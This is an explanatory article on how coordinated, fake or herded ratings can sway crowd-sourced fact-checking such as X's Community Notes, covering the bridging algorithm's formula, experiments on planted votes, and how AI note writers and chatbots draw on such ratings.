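# Manipulated votes and ratings in crowd-sourced fact-checking and in the AI systems that use them

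## Votes, ratings and notes as inputs to correction

In crowd-sourced fact-checking, some users of a platform write short corrections to misleading posts, other users rate those corrections, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which corrections the public sees. People who can manipulate the ratings can therefore influence which corrections appear. The best-known system is Community Notes, which the social network X (then Twitter) launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch.

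In March 2025 an account called Shadow of Ezra posted on X that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A contributor proposed a note refuting the claim, and about three hours later the note had enough support to appear under the post. Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful. After about a day the note disappeared from public view. *Get Noted* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review investigation, found the request in a Telegram message that no longer exists. The timing suggests that the campaign got the note removed but does not prove it, since other contributors could also have rated the note during those hours.

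A feedback signal is a vote, rating, review or visible sign of agreement that a person or system uses to judge content. The ratings in that episode were feedback signals, as are likes, star ratings in an online shop and clicks on the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer. Coordinated raters are accounts that rate according to a common plan, whether one person or many run them. Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one actor controls and presents as separate people. Telegram subscribers who did as the channel asked were coordinated raters. The reporting contains no indication that they were Sybil accounts, and each may have been a real person with one vote.

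### The life of a note

X calls users who write and rate notes "contributors". *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026), a study of the system's first four years, reports that contributors need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record. New contributors can rate notes immediately, but must earn the right to write them through a score that rises when their rating of a note matches its eventual status and falls when it does not. They can therefore attack a note with their ratings before they are allowed to write one.

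A contributor who finds a post misleading writes a note, usually with a link to a source. Others mark the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's algorithm then gives it one of three statuses, which the team that runs the system sets out in Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*:

- **Helpful**: contributors who normally disagree have agreed that the note helps, and everyone on X sees it under the post.
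- **Not Helpful**: they have agreed that it does not help, and it stays off the post.
- **Needs More Ratings**: they have reached no agreement, and only contributors see the note.

A bridging algorithm determines these statuses by scoring notes on support from people who usually disagree, rather than on total votes. X tells its users that a note needs support from "different points of view" before it appears.

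Mohammadi and colleagues found that 87.7% of all notes up to January 2025 remained in Needs More Ratings and only 8.3% reached Helpful, after an average delay of 26 hours. This is partly because many notes get too few ratings. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the notes in Needs More Ratings have fewer than ten, and ten is in effect the minimum for Helpful status. Even among notes by human writers that collected ten ratings or reached a verdict sooner, only about 10% became Helpful and 9% Not Helpful, which leaves roughly four in five without agreement.

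This default helps anyone who wants a correction removed, because they only have to stop the crowd from agreeing that the note is good, not convince it that the note is bad. The Kennedy note, for example, fell back to Needs More Ratings rather than Not Helpful.

X's staff do not restore such a note themselves. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues said they had built no button for promoting or demoting a single note and had never changed an individual note's status. They would act on an individual note only if it broke the platform's rules. If the system misbehaved, they would rather switch all of it off and improve it. They chose this approach so that people would trust the result, and it is probably one reason why people do. It also means that a wrongly hidden note can return only through ratings.

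### Who runs such systems

Three other large companies have adopted community notes systems modelled on X's. Meta, which announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States, now runs notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. As of September 2026, Meta's *Community Notes* page lists the United States as the only country where notes appear in public, with tests under way in 16 Latin American countries. Contributors must be over 18 and have an account more than six months old, with either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Their ratings count only after they have submitted ten. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match for AI disinformation* reports that only about 900 notes were published in the first six months, and that about 6% of proposed notes are published.

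TikTok calls its version Footnotes. When the feature opened to viewers in July 2025, TikTok (2025) reported nearly 80,000 qualified contributors in the United States and said that Footnotes also looks for agreement between people with different opinions.

On YouTube, eligible users in the United States can write notes in English, but third-party evaluators rate them, according to YouTube's *Write notes on videos* help page. The same evaluators assess the site's search results and recommendations. Subscribers to a Telegram channel cannot join this panel, so the channel cannot send them to vote. The drawback is that a group recruited for the company rates the notes instead of the community. YouTube intended this arrangement to be temporary. When it announced the pilot in *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos*, it planned to let contributors rate notes as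 well.

X remains the system that outsiders can study best, because it publishes both the scoring code and the ratings.

### Where AI comes in

AI systems now write many of the corrections that people rate. Since September 2025, X has allowed AI note writers, which are automated accounts that propose notes for human contributors to judge. The largest is X's own Community Writer, which produced 52% of the notes that reached Helpful status in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues. Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes an AI note writer for the American midterm elections. The bot's developer reports that raters may not publish a note even if it is accurate and neutrally worded.

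Developers also use votes to train and rank AI models. Miller and colleagues use past ratings and note statuses to train parts of the Community Writer, and X lets an AI writer submit more notes when its earlier ones have done well. AI writers choose posts from a feed that X builds from users' requests for notes and from questions such as whether a post is true. Chatbot developers similarly use preference feedback (users' thumbs-up, thumbs-down or A-versus-B choices) to help train a model or rank it against others. Someone who manipulates these votes can affect the answers given to people who never saw them.

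AI systems also read popular content. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers will come across reviews, upvoted comments and claims that many pages repeat. If a seller or a political group has faked that popularity, the chatbot may treat it as evidence, and the user will see only a confident answer.

### Why crowds can be accurate, and why independence matters

The classic argument for trusting a crowd is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 101 people judge independently whether a note is accurate, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, because independent mistakes largely cancel out. On average, about 61 people vote correctly and 40 incorrectly, and chance seldom erases a lead of about 20 votes.

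If 20 more accounts join and all cast the wrong vote, the correct side needs 61 of the 121 votes. All 61 must come from the original 101 people, who cast 60.6 correct votes on average, so the chance of a correct result drops to about 51%. With ten such accounts it would be about 85%, and with thirty about 16%.

The damage comes from coordination, because votes that all go the same way don't offset each other. If the 20 newcomers had tossed coins instead, their votes would mostly have offset each other, and the majority would still be right about 97% of the time.

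To reduce a vote to a coin toss, an attacker needs a coordinated group about as large as the honest voters' expected lead. With *n* honest voters who are each right with probability *p*, that lead is *n*(2*p* − 1). As a share of all votes cast, the group is (2*p* − 1)/(2*p*), or about 17% when honest voters are right 60% of the time and 9% when they are right 55% of the time, as they might be on a confusing topic. A larger crowd raises the number of accounts needed but not the share. Against 1,001 honest voters who are right 60% of the time, the attacker needs about 200. That number matters much more to someone who has to create or buy each account than to someone with 160,000 subscribers.

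Independence can also fail without an attacker. If the 101 voters take their opinions from five news sources, each followed by about a fifth of them and each right 60% of the time, there are in effect only five votes, and the majority is right about 68% of the time. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, says in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that community notes rely on the assumption that a diverse and independent set of contributors will rate in good faith. The Board warns that this assumption may not hold where someone can coordinate large numbers of accounts.

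Contributors judge whether a note is helpful, not just whether it is true, so the jury theorem applies only loosely. Published notes have still been mostly accurate where researchers have checked them. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate.

A stricter threshold does not prevent manipulation by coordinated votes, because it makes bad notes harder to force through but good notes easier to block. The Birdwatch pilot required 84% of a note's ratings to be helpful. Under that rule, 18 hostile ratings are enough to block a note that 90 honest raters all support, while an attacker needs 473 ratings to force through a note that the same 90 all reject. Baxter and colleagues say that they could not simply add up votes once the data and the algorithm were open to everyone, and that resistance to manipulation was one reason they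 chose a bridging algorithm.

### Bias, campaigning and fake accounts

A cluster of accounts might rate an accurate note as not helpful for any of at least three reasons, and the ratings may look much the same in each case.

Raters may be sincerely biased. Mohammadi and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that contributors tend to rate notes by political opponents as unhelpful. People who share an outlook will rate alike without coordinating, and at around the same time, because the same posts reach them. This rater bias can do harm by itself. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), which ran X's algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets, treats it as a separate problem from bad raters who try to suppress helpful notes, and finds the system vulnerable to both.

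The votes may also come from real people who were asked to cast them. The Shadow of Ezra episode was open campaigning, in which the organiser explicitly asks followers to vote a certain way. Some followers may have read the note and sincerely disliked it, and others may have voted out of loyalty, but a rating does not record the reason. CJR's reporters found the campaign by searching Telegram for the request, not by inspecting the votes.

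The accounts may also be fake. In 2026 X reported a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, of which 200 were posting about AI data centres. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center sentiments* notes that X did not say what the other accounts were posting about. The figure is therefore evidence of how many fake accounts one operation can hold, but not of an attack on notes.

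Outsiders can rarely settle which explanation is right. X has made contributors anonymous, so the public data do not link a rater to an X profile. The most prolific note writer in Mohammadi and colleagues' data wrote 33,186 notes, mainly warnings about cryptocurrency scams, that linked to a single antivirus site. The account looked automated, but the researchers could not confirm it. Platforms can also see IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts, according to a former Stanford Internet Observatory researcher writing in Agents of Influence's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. Even this information does not always establish who is behind a network.

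The explanation matters because the remedies differ. Phone verification makes Sybil accounts more expensive but does not stop 160,000 real subscribers, who can verify their own phones. A rule that discounts accounts for voting alike would catch some campaigns, but it would also discount people who simply agree with one another.

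## How visible votes and notes sway the people who see them

The jury theorem assumes that people vote without knowing how others have voted. Many websites break that assumption by showing a running score beside the voting buttons. A planted up-vote can then attract real ones, because a reader who sees a high score may take it as a sign of quality and add an up-vote, which makes the score a little more persuasive to the next reader.

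Copying other people is often sensible. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city, where a crowd waiting outside is useful evidence about the food. People have long exploited this habit by hiring audience members to applaud or placing fake bids at auctions.

### How an information cascade forms

In an information cascade, people set aside their own judgement because the choices they have seen others make outweigh it. Suppose a note is accurate, and readers vote one after another on whether it is. Each reader forms a private opinion that is right two times out of three and can see every earlier vote. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they go with their own opinion.

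1. The first reader happens to misjudge the note and votes "inaccurate".
2. The second reader makes the same mistake and votes the same way.
3. The third reader thinks the note is accurate. Two earlier votes point the other way, though, and each is as reliable as the third reader's own opinion. The odds are two to one against the note, so the third reader votes "inaccurate".
4. The fourth reader learns nothing from the third vote, because the third reader would have cast it whatever they privately thought. The fourth reader therefore copies the first two votes as well, and so does everybody after that.

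A thousand votes may then contain no more information than the first two. In this model, the first two readers are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. Otherwise their votes cancel and the process starts again, so the crowd ends up wrong one time in five. If an attacker secretly casts the first vote, the crowd ends up wrong about 47% of the time (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/5). Two planted votes at the start always decide the outcome, whereas the attacker in the earlier example needed about 20 accounts against 101 independent voters.

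Real people copy less than this. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed a laboratory version of the problem. Participants drew a coloured ball and guessed which of two urns it came from, after seeing all the earlier guesses. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of participants guessed wrong too. When about 64% were wrong, 57% did. In both cases most participants still guessed wrong, but the wrong majority was shrinking.

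### Planted votes on comments and posts

Copying of earlier ratings is hard to measure on a real site, because an item rated well both early and late may simply be good. *When Sheep Shop* (2018), a study of product ratings, deals with this by comparing the same product on two sites where its first ratings happened to differ. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor added the early votes themselves.

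In a five-month experiment, researchers randomly gave 101,281 comments on a news-aggregation site an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. The next person to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it, and these comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. The down-votes had no net effect because some readers followed them while others responded by voting the comment up. Sinan Aral, one of the researchers, told MIT News that people are more sceptical of negative influence. Duncan Watts, who has run similar experiments, suggested another explanation, that users of this site may have been inclined to vote positively anyway.

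The planted votes could have worked by changing people's opinions or by changing who voted. The *Science* paper on social influence bias (Taylor, 2013) found that both kinds of planted vote drew more people into voting, but found little evidence that they drew in a different sort of person, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. Positive herding appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT or general news.

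In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit with 93,019 posts and about 96,000 comments. They cast one random vote on an item within an hour of its appearance, checked its score four days later and subtracted their own vote. Their results for comments were nearly the reverse of the earlier results.

| Items | Final score after one planted up-vote | Final score after one planted down-vote |
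|---|---|---|
| Comments on a news site (Muchnik and colleagues) | 25% higher | No net change |
| Posts on Reddit (Glenski and Weninger) | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Comments on Reddit (Glenski and Weninger) | No significant change in the average | 37% lower |

The most likely reason is how the two sites ordered their content. The first site sorted comments by recency, so a planted vote changed a comment's score but not its position. Reddit sorts by votes and by default shows only the top 200 comments under a post. In a long thread, one down-vote may be enough to push a new comment out of sight, so that nobody sees it and corrects the score.

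Most Reddit posts in the experiment finished with a score of two or less, whatever the researchers did. The averages moved mainly because a few posts reached very high scores. An up-voted post was 24.6% more likely than an untouched one to reach a score of 2,000, so a planted up-vote mainly improves a post's small chance of a very high score and does little for the typical post.

The Reddit result is probably the better guide for Community Notes, because hostile ratings that strip a note of its Helpful status also remove it from public view. People who might have rated it helpful then no longer see it.

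### False popularity and how it corrects itself

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how a market changes when participants can see one another's choices. They offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the others into eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

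Popular songs were more dominant in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more from world to world, so quality alone did not decide success. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity instead of arranging them at random. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

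Salganik and Watts then falsified the counts in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants. They reversed the ranking, so that the most popular song appeared last with the lowest count. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs regained their popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) offers an explanation based on the original market's data. Other people's choices affected which songs participants tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

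Van de Rijt argues that such recoveries are normal, and that the worse of two options can keep its lead only if the next person's probability of choosing it is at least as high as its share of the choices so far. Suppose 15% of people would choose it independently, but 95% of the early choices went to it. If people weigh their own taste and the crowd's choices equally, the next person has only a 55% chance of choosing it. Its share falls, which weakens the signal for the next person, and it keeps falling towards 15%.

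If the false start in this example consists of 100 choices, the worse option stays ahead until roughly 420 more people have chosen. A popular song or a viral post may attract that many people, but few notes get that many ratings, and many never get ten.

Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment in which 5,068 people answered seven either-or questions on topics such as wallpaper, music and fictional election candidates. The less popular answer to each question started with a fake lead of about 93%. All seven leads disappeared, and the better-liked answer won. In a separate condition, participants could choose only between answers that reached them through earlier participants, so they were more likely to see popular answers. The less popular answer kept its lead on two of the seven questions in that condition. A false score seems to wear off if enough people vote, but it can last if it also controls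 which answers people see.

### Fake ratings and buyers

Sellers who buy reviews hope that false popularity will attract customers. The evidence that it does is fairly good, though the size of the effect varies a lot. In one field experiment, van de Rijt and his colleagues gave unfunded Kickstarter projects either no donations, one or four. Projects with four planted donations went on to receive about eight times as many further donations as those with none, but less than twice as many as those with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The planted donations did not change how many projects reached their funding goal.

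The team also planted positive ratings on good product reviews at the site Epinions. Reviews with four fake ratings received only 1.19 times as many later positive ratings as those with none. Glenski and Weninger cite an older experiment with a stronger result. In it, researchers randomly inflated the download counts of software, and users became significantly more likely to download the programs whose counts were inflated the most.

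None of these experiments planted written reviews and then counted purchases, so they don't show how much a fake review adds to sales. They do support the claim that fake popularity brings in customers, especially when the count would otherwise be zero.

### What changes when a note appears

A note under a post also shows readers how other people judged the post, with an explanation. Its effect on reposts is the best measured, because reposts are time-stamped.

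In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied 40,074 posts using synthetic controls. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of posts without notes that had followed the same path until the note appeared. They estimated that notes reduced subsequent reposts by 45.7%. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in reposts after a note with the change among similar posts over the same period. Across 237,677 posts and their chains of reposts, they estimated a 62.0% reduction.

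These figures cover only the period after readers can see the note. Over a post's whole life, Slaughter and colleagues found a reduction of only 11.4%. Dividing this by the reduction after the note appeared suggests that about three quarters of the reposts had already happened by then. This delay may also help to explain why another analysis by Chuai and colleagues, cited in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), found that notes had no effect on engagement with misinformation.

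Notes reduced later reposts by 55.1% on right-leaning posts and 41.8% on left-leaning ones, and prevented more reposts of images and videos than of plain text. Notes that appeared sooner were associated with larger reductions. Notes on old posts were sometimes associated with an increase in reposts, perhaps because they drew new attention to the posts. Slaughter and colleagues caution that these comparisons between kinds of post show associations and do not prove cause.

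Speed therefore matters a great deal, and notes are slow. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies online extremism and disinformation, found a median delay of 15.6 hours between a post and its note in the year to March 2025. ISD's *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) also looked at 50 widely seen false or harmful posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton. The posts had more than 111 million views in total, but only 10% of them ever showed a note, after a median of 46 hours. Half of the rest had at least one proposed note that did not get enough support.

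For someone who wants to protect a false post, delaying the note by a day may therefore achieve most of what removing it permanently would.

### Deletions and trust

Notes also affect the person who wrote the post. Chuai and colleagues found that a note raised the odds that the author would delete the post by 103.4%. Odds differ from probability, so if 10% of authors would have deleted their posts anyway, a note would raise that share to about 18%. When notes on misleading posts are withheld, the posts go uncorrected and more of them stay online.

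The evidence on belief comes mostly from experiments that show people posts with and without notes. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* describes one in which participants who saw notes were better at identifying misleading posts. Whatever their politics, participants also trusted notes more than bare labels such as "checked by fact-checkers". The ISD researchers attribute this trust mainly to the context a note supplies. They add that it may partly depend on notes avoiding the most divisive subjects, and could fall if notes covered those subjects more often.

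Readers would presumably place the same trust in an inaccurate note that coordinated raters had gotten published. They see the explanation and the implied agreement behind it, but not who rated the note.

### Designs that reduce copying

The simplest remedy is to hide the tally until a person has voted. Glenski and Weninger report that Wu and Huberman compared an online platform that showed earlier ratings before people voted with one that did not. Opinions followed regular patterns on the platform that hid ratings, but on the other they tended to end up either neutral or in a polarised consensus, with new ratings reinforcing the old ones and becoming more extreme.

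Hiding vote counts is not enough if the order of posts still shows which ones are popular. In another experiment, Lerman and Hogg asked people to read and rate posts in various orders. Random order produced the least biased ratings, while ranking by popularity let small early differences lead to inconsistent results. In the music experiments, popularity also influenced people more when songs were listed in order of popularity.

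Showing items in random order makes readers read through a lot of uninteresting material, and they may leave. A site can reduce this problem by showing new items to a random sample of users first and ranking the items only after enough independent votes have come in. Early votes would then have less influence over who sees an item next.

These measures protect honest voters from being swayed by planted votes. They do much less against coordinated raters, who have decided how to vote before they open the page.

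## How Community Notes turns ratings into a decision

The way a platform combines votes can limit the influence of coordinated raters. The Birdwatch pilot's 84% rule only counted votes. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that it ignored raters' past behaviour, so eight people who always voted together counted as eight separate votes.

The current method first estimates how each rater is likely to vote on a note, then gives the note credit mainly for support that the estimate does not explain. If a rater has approved nearly every note critical of one party, another approval is weak evidence that the note is good. Approval from someone who usually rejects those notes is much stronger evidence.

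### The formula

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model. It uses matrix factorization, which film and shopping sites use to recommend things. Imagine a huge table with a row for every rater and a column for every note. Most of the cells are empty, because nobody rates more than a small fraction of the notes. Matrix factorization explains the filled cells with a few hidden numbers for each row and each column. In Community Notes a rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0, and the model predicts each rating like this:

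predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful. It is one number for the whole system, about 0.17 in X's data.
- i_u is the leniency of rater *u*. Someone who approves of almost everything has a high i_u.
- i_n is the helpfulness score of note *n*, the part of its support that neither lenient raters nor a shared viewpoint explains.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint scores of the rater and the note. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they have opposite signs, it goes down.

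For example, if a note has a viewpoint score of +0.8, the model adds 0.4 to the predicted rating for a rater at +0.5 and subtracts 0.4 for a rater at −0.5.

Community Notes needs one verdict for everybody, so it uses i_n as the note's score, whereas a film site would use the whole formula to predict what each customer will like. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, the basic rule is that X publishes a note only if i_n is above 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and +0.5. In the original version, a note with a score of −0.08 or below became Not Helpful, and notes in between stayed in Needs More Ratings.

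*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a graph of one note's raters. Each rater is a point, with their viewpoint score on the horizontal axis and their rating, minus μ and their leniency, on the vertical axis. The model fits the best straight line through the points. The line's slope is f_n, and its height at viewpoint zero is i_n, the support the model predicts from a rater who leans neither way.

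### Why the penalties matter

Many combinations of numbers can fit the same ratings. If eight people at +0.5 all approve of a note, the note may be excellent, or it may just appeal to people at +0.5. Both explanations fit the ratings, so the model has to be designed to favor one of them.

That preference comes from the way X fits the numbers. The fitting procedure looks for the values that make this total, summed over all ratings, as small as possible:

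(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The first part is the squared error. The rest are penalties, which keep the hidden numbers small unless larger ones reduce the error by more than they add in penalties. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so the model attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint before attributing any to the note's helpfulness. Wojcik and colleagues chose this weighting because they thought publishing a bad note would do more harm to the community and to the system's reputation than missing a good one.

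The choice of penalties has a large effect. With the published penalties, the note that eight people at +0.5 approve gets a helpfulness score of 0.35 and stays hidden. If both penalties were 0.03, its helpfulness score would be 0.65 and its viewpoint score 0.32, so it would pass both tests.

### A worked example

The table below applies the published penalties to five small sets of ratings. It sets μ to 0.17 and every rater's leniency to zero, holds the raters' viewpoint scores fixed, and counts the penalties once per rating, as in the formula above.

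| Ratings | Share helpful | i_n | f_n | Bridging rule | Pilot's 84% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at +0.5 and five at −0.5, all helpful | 100% | 0.72 | 0 | Published | Published |
| Eight at +0.5, all helpful | 100% | 0.35 | 0.86 | Hidden | Published |
| Eight at +0.5 helpful, two at −0.5 not helpful | 80% | 0.31 | 0.92 | Hidden | Hidden |
| Eight at +0.5 and two at −0.5, all helpful | 100% | 0.68 | 0.16 | Published | Published |
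| Five at +0.5 and five at −0.5, one on each side not helpful | 80% | 0.55 | 0 | Published | Hidden |

The note with equal numbers of raters from each side, all of whom rated it helpful, is the simplest to check. Each rating is 0.83 above μ. Both sides gave the same ratings, so viewpoint explains none of the support and f_n is zero. The penalty then shrinks 0.83 to 0.83/1.15, or 0.72.

The model treats one-sided support as partisan until raters on the other side also approve. If eight raters at +0.5 approve and nobody else votes, it attributes their approval partly to the note's general helpfulness, i_n, and partly to the note's viewpoint, f_n. For unanimous raters who share viewpoint *x*, the sums reduce to i_n = 0.83/(1.15 + 5*x*²), and f_n is 5*x* times i_n. At *x* = 0.5, i_n is 0.35 and f_n is 0.86, so the model would predict a rating of only 0.08 from someone at −0.5.

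This is why two hostile votes from raters at −0.5, which the model predicted, lower the score only from 0.35 to 0.31. Two helpful votes from raters at −0.5 are unexpected and raise the score to 0.68. A couple of raters on the less represented side can therefore decide whether a note appears.

If eight raters with a viewpoint factor of +0.3 all rated a note helpful, its i_n would be 0.52, well above the 0.40 threshold. The note would stay hidden only because its f_n, 0.78, would exceed the limit.

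The two notes with 80% approval get different results because the method considers who objects as well as how many. The note fails when both objectors are on the same side and passes when there is one on each side. If approval is unrelated to viewpoint, a note in this example needs about 63% approval (0.40 × 1.15 + 0.17). Real raters are somewhat more lenient than those in the table. Selvam and colleagues put their average i_u at 0.17, which would raise the requirement to about 80%. Both figures are below the pilot's 84%, so the new rule allows more dissent when it is spread across both sides, but it allows much less one-sided support.

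X's live scorer bases the penalties on the average number of ratings per note across the whole dataset. A note with few ratings therefore gets the same penalties as one with an average number, which pulls its score towards zero. In the table, the penalties instead grow in proportion to the note's own ratings, so eight thousand unanimous raters at +0.5 would give it no higher a score than eight would.

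The effect is considerable for notes with few ratings. X's totals for January 2025 average about 69 ratings per note. With that average, the note in the table with evenly split raters and unanimous approval would drop from 0.72 to 0.41, barely enough to appear, while 500 ratings in the same pattern would give it 0.81. The exact figures would differ slightly because the scorer leaves out some notes and raters before it takes the average. A one-sided note still would not appear, because its score cannot rise above 0.37 however many raters at +0.5 approve it.

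### Where a viewpoint score comes from

The model calculates contributors' viewpoint scores from their ratings alone. Contributors do not tell X their politics, and the model does not use whom they follow or what they post. Meta explains the idea with three people who watch the same sports videos. Alex and Harshita rate the same five football notes helpful, and Maria rates all five not helpful. Alex and Harshita probably see football alike, so their agreement about the next football note would be less informative than Maria's agreement with them.

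A contributor's viewpoint score is calculated in much the same way as a note's. Suppose a contributor has rated ten notes, five with a viewpoint score of +0.5 and five with −0.5, all with a helpfulness score of 0.33. If the contributor rated four of the +0.5 notes and one of the −0.5 notes helpful, and the rest not helpful, their viewpoint score would be about +0.54. Rating all the +0.5 notes helpful and all the −0.5 notes not helpful would give +0.89. Rating all ten helpful would give a viewpoint score of zero and an i_u of 0.43, which indicates a lenient rater.

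The raters at +0.5 in the worked example are therefore partisan but not extreme. They approve of roughly four in five notes from their own side and one in five from the other.

X estimates the notes' and raters' scores together because each depends on the other. The signs of the viewpoint scores are arbitrary, since swapping plus and minus throughout would leave every prediction unchanged. The viewpoint axis represents whatever raters disagree about most, which in the United States is party politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative viewpoint score, while 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had a positive one.

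A viewpoint score summarizes the ratings an account has submitted. The model cannot distinguish sincere ratings from insincere ones.

### The helpfulness filter

X runs the calculation twice. The first run gives each note a provisional status. X then checks how well each rater's votes matched those statuses, drops the raters who did badly, and fits the model again without them to determine what the public sees.

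A contributor must have rated at least ten notes that have each received five or more ratings. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, the contributor must then have a rater helpfulness score of at least 0.66, which means matching the outcome about two thirds of the time. Despite its name, this score is unrelated to i_n. X calculates it as (*s* − 10*h*)/*t*, where *t* is the number of ratings that qualify for the check, *s* is the number of those that matched the note's final status, and *h* is the number of notes the contributor rated helpful even though raters across viewpoints strongly agreed they were abusive.

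If 21 of a contributor's 30 qualifying ratings matched, the contributor's score is 0.70 and their ratings stay in the second run. Approving one abusive note would cut the score to 0.37 and remove all of their ratings from that run.

A rating counts toward a contributor's record only if it is made within 48 hours of the note's creation, before X releases the rating data, and normally before the note first leaves Needs More Ratings. Without these limits, a contributor could build a perfect record by looking up old notes and copying their status. Late ratings still affect the note.

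X also ignores ratings from note writers who have fewer than five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one, or whose notes score below 0.05 on average. Wojcik and colleagues report that the filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings in the pilot data.

The filter should catch people who vote at random and people who reject every note from the other side, even those their own side likes. But it measures agreement with the outcome, so it can also remove a well-informed person who is often in the minority. Because it compares raters with a consensus they helped create, it can fail when there are many hostile raters. A rating on a note that never leaves Needs More Ratings doesn't count for or against the rater, so the filter doesn't penalize people who help keep a good note there.

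### What the system has produced

By the end of January 2025, contributors had cast 126.9 million ratings on 1.85 million notes. Selvam and colleagues give the breakdown:

| Ratings | Share | Note status | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 59.7% | Helpful | 7.9% |
| Somewhat helpful | 3.1% | Needs More Ratings | 88.1% |
| Not helpful | 37.2% | Not Helpful | 4.0% |

Most ratings are favourable, yet few notes become Helpful. Part of the gap comes from notes arguing that a post needs no correction, rather than from disagreement among raters. These make up about 27% of notes, and X does not intend to show them to the public. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that about 12% of notes calling a post misleading had reached Helpful by March 2025. They also found that 28.9% of contributors had rated fewer than ten notes, too few for the model to use.

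Among notes less than two weeks old in the January data, the median helpfulness score was 0.24. A typical note therefore has some support that raters' viewpoints don't explain, but well below what it needs to be rated helpful.

The basic formula accounts for most of X's decisions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran it on 133 million ratings and compared the results with the statuses X had assigned. A randomly chosen Helpful note had a higher i_n than a randomly chosen note without that status about 92% of the time. The safeguards X has added on top of the formula probably explain some of the remaining differences.

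Meta started from the same open-source algorithm, but its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) describes Meta's own consensus algorithm. The formula and thresholds above may therefore not apply to notes on Facebook or Instagram.

### Does it choose better notes than a count?

Wojcik and colleagues tested this with surveys of Twitter users who were not Birdwatch contributors. In December 2021 they showed 7,387 people misleading tweets, some with a note and some without. The 38 notes came from the best-scoring notes of eight ranking methods, including the old 84% rule. Compared with people who saw no note, those who saw notes picked by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, and those who saw notes picked by matrix factorization were 41% less likely.

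Democrats also rated the new method's notes about three percentage points more helpful than the baselines' notes, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful. The larger gain came from the group that had liked the old selection less, which is what a bridging algorithm should achieve.

The 41% is probably too high, because the team used the same survey to choose among the methods, and the method that scores best in such a comparison usually does so partly by chance. In a new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, notes chosen by the algorithm reduced agreement by about 26%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second survey used different notes and included some that scored below the bar for publication. It also left out the 84% rule, so it did not compare the two methods again. The evidence for the algorithm's broader appeal seems fairly good, but the size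 of its advantage in correcting false beliefs remains uncertain.

### What the score leaves out

The formula does not measure whether a note is true. The model uses who rated a note and how they rated it, but not the note's text, its sources or the post it is attached to. If people on both sides believe the same falsehood, a note that repeats it can score 0.72 like any other. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe. They hoped that inaccurate or poorly written notes would be less likely to appeal to people with different beliefs.

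That hope is reasonable, and it fits the high accuracy researchers have found in published notes. One important way voters fail to be independent, in the jury theorem's sense, is that people with the same politics make the same mistakes. The algorithm corrects for this, but not for mistakes that voters share for other reasons.

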